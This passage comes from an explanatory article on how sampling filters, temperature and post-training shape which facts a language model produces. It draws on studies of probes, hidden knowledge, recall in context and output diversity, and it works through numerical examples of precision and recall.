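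Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if many steps force a choice between precision and coverage, the share of valid texts a filter can reach shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps. Suppose that at each of 50 steps, a filter must give up about 10% of the valid continuations to keep its loss of precision below about 5%. To produce valid texts 80% of the time, the filter can accept a loss of 5% or more at only four steps. It must give up 10% of the valid continuations at each of the other 46, so it can reach only about 1% of the valid texts. Many of the unreachable texts will have reachable paraphrases.

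These labels measure whether a text, such as the story about Obsidian City, reads well, not whether it contains knowledge. In the task closest to an inventory of knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state. The model ranked valid tokens above invalid ones, so a cutoff based only on the number of valid tokens at each step could reach every state with equal probability and produce nothing else. Ordinary filters fell short because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. So for one famous, closed list, the tail just below the usual cutoffs was knowledge. The study does not test obscure facts, which are probably harder to separate from mistakes.

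### Why a temperature above one does not bring it back

Raising the temperature to recover rare correct answers also brings in errors. It flattens the distribution, which makes every rare token more likely relative to the top one, and far more of the rare tokens are wrong than correct. For example, a model might give its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, ten other correct answers 0.005 each, and 50,000 wrong tokens 0.000001 each.

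| Temperature | Favourite | Ten other correct answers | Wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 60% | 8% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

As temperature rises, the ten other correct answers gain a little probability at first, then lose probability to the wrong tokens. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) found much the same in practice in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. On programming problems and story writing, raising the temperature above one widened the range of good outputs slightly or not at all, then narrowed it. They explain that the true distribution allows only a few tokens in most contexts, while softmax gives every token some probability. They estimate that 90% of the probability lies on 0.03% of the vocabulary in code and 3.9% in stories.

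Filters applied after temperature often fail to prevent the errors that high temperature causes. Roush and colleagues found that the median number of tokens kept by nucleus sampling at 0.9 rose from 2 at temperature 1 to about 90,000 at temperature 2. At temperature 1.5, their coding agent solved no tasks, whether it used that filter or none.

A well-placed cutoff would make high temperatures useful. In the example above, min-p of 0.05 with a temperature of two keeps all eleven correct answers, deletes every wrong token, and raises the combined probability of the ten rarer answers to 43%. If each of those ten had a probability of 0.002, the same setting would delete them all. To place the cutoff well, a researcher would need to know where the valid answers end at every step, and no cutoff can separate valid tokens from invalid ones when they alternate in the ranking.

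### Precision and recall for an inventory

Verine and colleagues describe the trade-off with two terms. Precision is the share of a model's output that is possible under the true distribution, and recall is the share of the true distribution that the model can produce. Since temperature never makes anything impossible, they use graded versions, in which q is the decoder's distribution over texts and p* the true one:

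precision = Σ min(λ p*(x), q(x)), with λ large

recall = Σ min(p*(x), q(x) / λ), with λ small

With λ at 0.1, for example, a text counts fully towards recall if the decoder gives it at least a tenth of its true probability.

These measures weight each text by its probability, whereas an inventory counts each name once. Suppose a model is about to name a composer. Twelve famous composers have a probability of 0.08 each, sixty lesser-known ones and ten invented ones have 0.0005 each, and 10,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.005. The table shows the average result of 10,000 draws. Precision is the share of listed entries that are real composers, and recall is the share of the 72 real composers that appear.

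| Method | Entries | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus 0.9 | 12 | 100% | 17% |
| Nucleus 0.99 | 72 | 88% | 88% |
| Ancestral, unchecked | 131 | 54% | 99% |
| Ancestral, entries seen at least twice | 79 | 88% | 97% |
| Ancestral, checked against a complete catalogue | 72 | 100% | 99% |
| Ancestral, checked against a catalogue missing half the lesser-known names | 42 | 100% | 58% |

Weighted by probability, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would have a recall of 97% instead of 17%.

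Almost half the entries in the ancestral list are wrong. A researcher can remove false entries afterwards, as Li and colleagues did when they checked theorems and diseases against databases, but cannot restore names that the decoder never produced. Checking the list against the catalogue that lacks half the lesser-known names still leaves more than three times as many composers as nucleus sampling at 0.9. Leaving the tail in is therefore better for an inventory with a decent verifier.

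Without a verifier, repetition helps separate real names from nonsense, because each nonsense token is so rare that it almost never appears twice, while the real names appear about five times each. This works only if the sample is large compared with the number of items. In the earlier example with 100,000 items, 3,495 of the 4,320 items found in 10,000 ancestral draws appeared just once, so requiring two appearances would discard four-fifths of a list that contained no errors.

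### Inventions, lucky guesses and learned mistakes

Repetition does not filter out the ten invented composers, because they appear as often as the real ones. Many facts also have no catalogue to check against, such as who taught a minor composer or where her first symphony premiered. A model that has learned what such facts usually look like can produce any number of convincing false ones, which fall in the tail alongside the true ones. An unfiltered list of such claims is therefore a set of candidates, and the defenders of truncation may well be right that most of what a filter removes is error.

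A verifier can also accept things the model never learned. If a model makes up a German composer called Johann Schmidt by combining a common first name with a common surname, a large enough catalogue will probably contain one, and the name will pass the check. Asking the model for his dates or works would help expose the guess, because a model that had learned about the real man should get them right more often than chance.

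The opposite error is to discard a false output that the model did learn from its training text. "Mariano Rahoy", a misspelling that Tiwari and Suh found in training data, would fail any check against a list of prime ministers. A researcher who wants a list of true facts should delete it, but one who wants to know what the model learned should search the training text instead, if the developer has published it.

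## What sampling at temperature one still misses

A verifier can check only the items that appear in a sample. Ancestral sampling gives every item some chance of appearing, but many never do. The sample may be too small to include something the training text hardly mentions. The model may have learned a fact well but seldom produce it after the prompts the researcher chose. Or post-training may have made an item rare that the base model mentions fairly often. All three causes leave a count of zero in the inventory, and they can all affect the same item. More draws address the first cause, a different prompt addresses the second, and sampling from the base model addresses the third.

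### A thousand answers and no correct one

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models store facts that they almost never state. The researchers put about 1,700 questions to post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each question was about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature one and used another language model to compare them with a reference answer.

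For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. By the 3/n rule, this means that the combined probability of all correct answers to such a question is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That bound holds only if no filter was applied during sampling. The paper and its appendix give the temperature but mention neither top-p nor top-k, so the researchers probably intended plain ancestral sampling, but a default setting in their software could still have removed some answers.

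To find out whether the models had learned the missing answers, Gekhman and colleagues defined knowledge as a matter of ranking. A model knows the answer to a question to the degree that it scores correct answers above wrong ones:

K = (correct, wrong) pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all such pairs

The result depends on where the score comes from. The researchers tried three scores based on the model's output: the probability of the answer under forced scoring, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. They compared these with a probe, a linear classifier that takes as input the model's hidden state (an internal vector) after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. When the samples did not include the correct answer, the researchers added it to the candidates.

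The probe gave a higher K than any of the output scores for every model and every type of question. The average gap over the best output score was 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was still 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1% under forced scoring. Forced scoring doesn't depend on the sampler, so a hidden filter can't account for the low probability of these answers.

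For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine, Gemma answered "BMW" with a probability of 76% and "Volvo" with 1.2%, and never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four wrong ones. This is a weak example, because any method that favoured answers repeating a word from the question would also have ranked them first.

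Drawing more samples would have helped little. For Mistral's answers about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 draws added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found.

### Whether a trained classifier shows what a model knows

A probe is a separate, trained program, so its success could reflect what it learned in training. Among questions with no correct sample, the probe ranked the correct answer first about one time in eight, which is unlikely to be luck. The paper's counts for the spouse questions imply an average of more than 200 different answers per question, and a random ordering of 200 candidates puts the right one first only 0.5% of the time.

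The probe's success may partly reflect a learned preference for tidy names over garbled ones, rather than the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at temperature 2, where models often write badly. A preference for tidy names would favour the reference answers, which come from a database. But it can't fully explain the result, because the probe also had to rank the reference answer above the wrong answers the model was most likely to give, such as "BMW", which are just as tidy.

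In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logical arguments and used probes to predict which conclusions were correct. A predictor that used only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, did as well as the probes or better. When the answers from a 4-billion-parameter model were marked carefully, this predictor beat the probe by 12 to 13 percentage points.

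They then removed those visible clues by asking models to judge ready-made conclusions with a yes or a no. A model with 0.6 billion parameters said yes to all 1,200, half of which were false. Given one true and one false conclusion, a probe scored the true one higher 96% of the time, while comparing the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model favoured "yes" throughout, but less strongly for false conclusions, so shifting the threshold by one fixed amount raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe was barely better than the logits, at 98.9% against 98.0%.

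Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues' results partly support this, since asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than using the probability of producing it. But this helps little with making an inventory, because a model's probability of saying yes to "Volvo Buses" is not its probability of writing "Volvo Buses", and only the second determines how likely the name is to appear in a list the model writes. Like forced scoring, probes and yes-or-no questions require the researcher to supply the candidate.

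So there is good evidence that models can recognise answers they don't produce, but much weaker evidence that only a probe can detect those answers. The 40% figure is best read as a result for one probe, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of fact.

### Facts that come out in the right context

A fact that a model almost never states after one prompt may be its most likely continuation after another. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for this difference by writing ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They collected more than 4 million graded responses from 13 models, eight per question, at temperature one.

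Their definitions rely only on the model's responses. A model encodes a fact if it can complete the fact in its original context. To test this, the researchers give the model the article up to the missing name and ask it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what comes next. More than half of its gradable responses to at least one of these tasks must be correct. A model knows a fact if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the article. Two ask for the name that comes later in the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two ask the reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). A model recalls a fact if it both encodes and knows it.

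GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. The gap between encoding and recall was larger for rare facts, those from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages.

| GPT-5 | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 98.4% | 90.7% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 77.8% | 52.9% |
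| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 93.8% | 79.3% |

Calderon and colleagues infer that frontier models now fail on rare facts mainly because they can't recall them, and much less because they never learned them. Their definitions exaggerate the contrast. They count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had the same independent chance of passing each question, with or without the article. At 94%, it would encode 99.6% of the facts and know 78%. At 85%, it would encode 98% and know 52%. A modest difference in difficulty between common and rare facts could produce a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall.

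Among facts that models couldn't recall directly, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded ones in models trained to reason, but at most about 20% of those that weren't encoded. Multiple-choice results also suggest that models hold facts they fail to recall. GPT-5 recalled 74% of facts when the question was reversed, compared with 83% otherwise, but it did slightly better on the reversed questions when the answer was among the options. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) interpret the pattern as evidence that thinking mostly retrieves facts the model already holds and seldom works them out from others.

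*Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes two ways this could happen. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation, which helps even if its content is irrelevant. The model may also write down related facts, which make the answer more likely. These facts are the kind of context that the encoding test supplies.

Context matters to an inventory because a fact's overall probability is a sum over the contexts in which the model might state it:

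P(fact) = Σ P(context) × P(fact | context)

Suppose a model correctly names Louise Farrenc's publisher 90% of the time after several paragraphs about her life, and never otherwise. If one in ten million texts generated from a nearly empty prompt contains such paragraphs, the publisher appears in about one in eleven million. A sample of 16,000 texts would almost certainly miss it, but a researcher who prompted the model with such paragraphs would get it in one or two samples. Calderon and colleagues suspect that a suitable prompt would bring out much of the knowledge that other researchers have found only with probes.

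The 95% to 98% figure applies to facts that appear in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training data. A model may well not have learned who Farrenc's publisher was.

### Topics settled before the first word

The models in these tests were mostly post-trained, so their high encoding rates suggest that post-training leaves most facts in place. But it narrows the range of things a model brings up unasked. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested a base model and its post-trained version on eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and drew 50 replies to each at temperature one. On all eight, the post-trained model repeated its most common topic more often than the base model repeated its own, and it named fewer different topics.

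Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the post-trained model as committing to a topic before its first token. This is true in a statistical sense if nearly all replies are about the same food, because the request alone has then practically decided the topic. To look for signs of a plan, they also forced the reply to "Think of a food" to begin with "Haggis is". The post-trained model was less certain about the words that followed than when the same beginning answered a request to describe haggis, while the base model was more certain. This fits the idea that the forced topic clashed with one the post-trained model had already settled on.

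Another experiment used the vectors that a model stores for each token of a request and consults while it writes. The researchers let the model answer an open request, then replaced the stored vectors with those from a request about a particular topic, such as haggis. In all eight subjects, some version of this swap led the model to report that someone else had written the start of its reply. The model evidently compares its reply with something stored at the request. But the request about haggis names haggis, so the experiment doesn't show that an open request already contains a choice of topic.

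The main consequence for studying filters is that the model may have little left to choose between at the word where a reply names its topic. In Llama 3.1 70B's own chat replies, the median entropy per token was 0.02, equivalent to a choice among 1.02 equally likely tokens. When the same post-trained model read ordinary web text without the chat format, the median was 1.74, or about 5.7 tokens.

Both the assistant format and the model's own preceding text lowered the entropy, so some of the narrowing comes from the assistant role rather than the whole model. That supports Kwon and Zou's decision to leave out the chat template in their survey, though leaving it out may work less well for some models. After training on sample answers, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model showed extra certainty about its own text only in the assistant's turn. After training on preferences, it showed this extra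 certainty outside that turn as well.

Fifty replies are too few to show what happened to rare topics. By the 3/n rule, a food that never came up in them could still have a probability of up to 6%.

### Experiments in which the decoder made little difference

If post-training has already removed most of the visible variety, changing the decoder should have little effect, and several experiments found this. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories that people and models wrote from the same 44 prompts. Part of the study used three versions of OLMo 3 7B, saved after successive stages of post-training, and tried every combination of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and four top-p values from 0.85 to 1.0.

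To measure self-similarity, a judge read a story by one model and decided which of two other stories had the more similar narrative, one by the same model or one by a different writer. Self-similarity is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picked the same model's story. Top-p had no consistent effect on it. Temperature clearly affected only one version of the model, the one trained on sample answers but not yet on preferences. Its self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The self-similarity of the two later versions hardly changed with temperature.

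Liu found that post-training raised the share of questions with ten equivalent answers from 1.0% to 28.5% in Qwen3-14B, and also varied the decoder on 200 questions. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 raised the post-trained model's share to 33.5%, and a temperature of 0.7 raised it to 30%. These increases are small compared with the effect of post-training, and with so few questions they could be chance. Yang and colleagues report a similar contrast in task performance, which typically varied by less than 10% across decoder settings for post-trained models and by up to 31% for base models.

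These results concern typical outputs, so filters can still harm an inventory. The composer example, with its twelve famous and sixty lesser-known names, shows the difference. Suppose the earlier probabilities are the base model's, and post-training raises Mozart's to 98% and lowers all the others in proportion.

| Model and decoder | Chance that two texts name the same composer | Different names in 50 texts | Different names in 10,000 texts |
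|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ancestral sampling | 7.8% | 13 | 72 |
| Base, nucleus 0.9 | 8.3% | 12 | 12 |
| Post-trained, ancestral sampling | 96% | 2 | 18 |
| Post-trained, nucleus 0.9 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Over 10,000 texts, the filter removes five-sixths of the names the base model would otherwise produce, and 17 of the 18 the post-trained model would. Comparing pairs of texts, or counting names in only fifty, reveals a large effect from post-training but almost none from the filter. Post-training makes the other names rare without eliminating them, and the filter then deletes them because they are rare. Post-training also raises the average wait for a given lesser-known composer from 2,000 texts to about 92,000, so switching off the filter is necessary to recover these names but not nearly enough.

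The story study could not have detected this kind of loss. It used two stories per prompt, or 88 per model at each setting, and its judge compared whole narratives, so a filter could have removed every unusual name without changing the result. The judge was also a small model that agreed with human readers in 77% of cases, so it could easily have missed modest effects even in the narratives.

The nearly equal recall at T = 0 and T = 1 in *Blind Men and the Elephant* needs a different explanation. Each of the paper's 1,094 questions has at least two accepted answers because reliable sources disagree. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. Models were asked to give every value they remembered, and recall counted as complete only if a single response contained them all. The paper also lists top-p and top-k filters among its usual settings for the Gemma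 and Qwen models. If these filters stayed on during the temperature comparison, three of the four models in it never ran under ancestral sampling.

More basically, the test measures how good one response is on average, while coverage depends on what many responses contain together. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving a complete answer on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, and that greedy decoding always gives the more likely outcome. With one response per question, both methods score 50%. With ten, greedy decoding still scores 50%, while sampling produces at least one complete answer for 99.7% of the questions.

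In Gekhman and colleagues' data, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, while a single draw at temperature one was right only 13.3% of the time. Yet with 1,000 draws per question, at least one answer was correct for 44.3% of the questions. The researchers suspect that some of these were lucky guesses.
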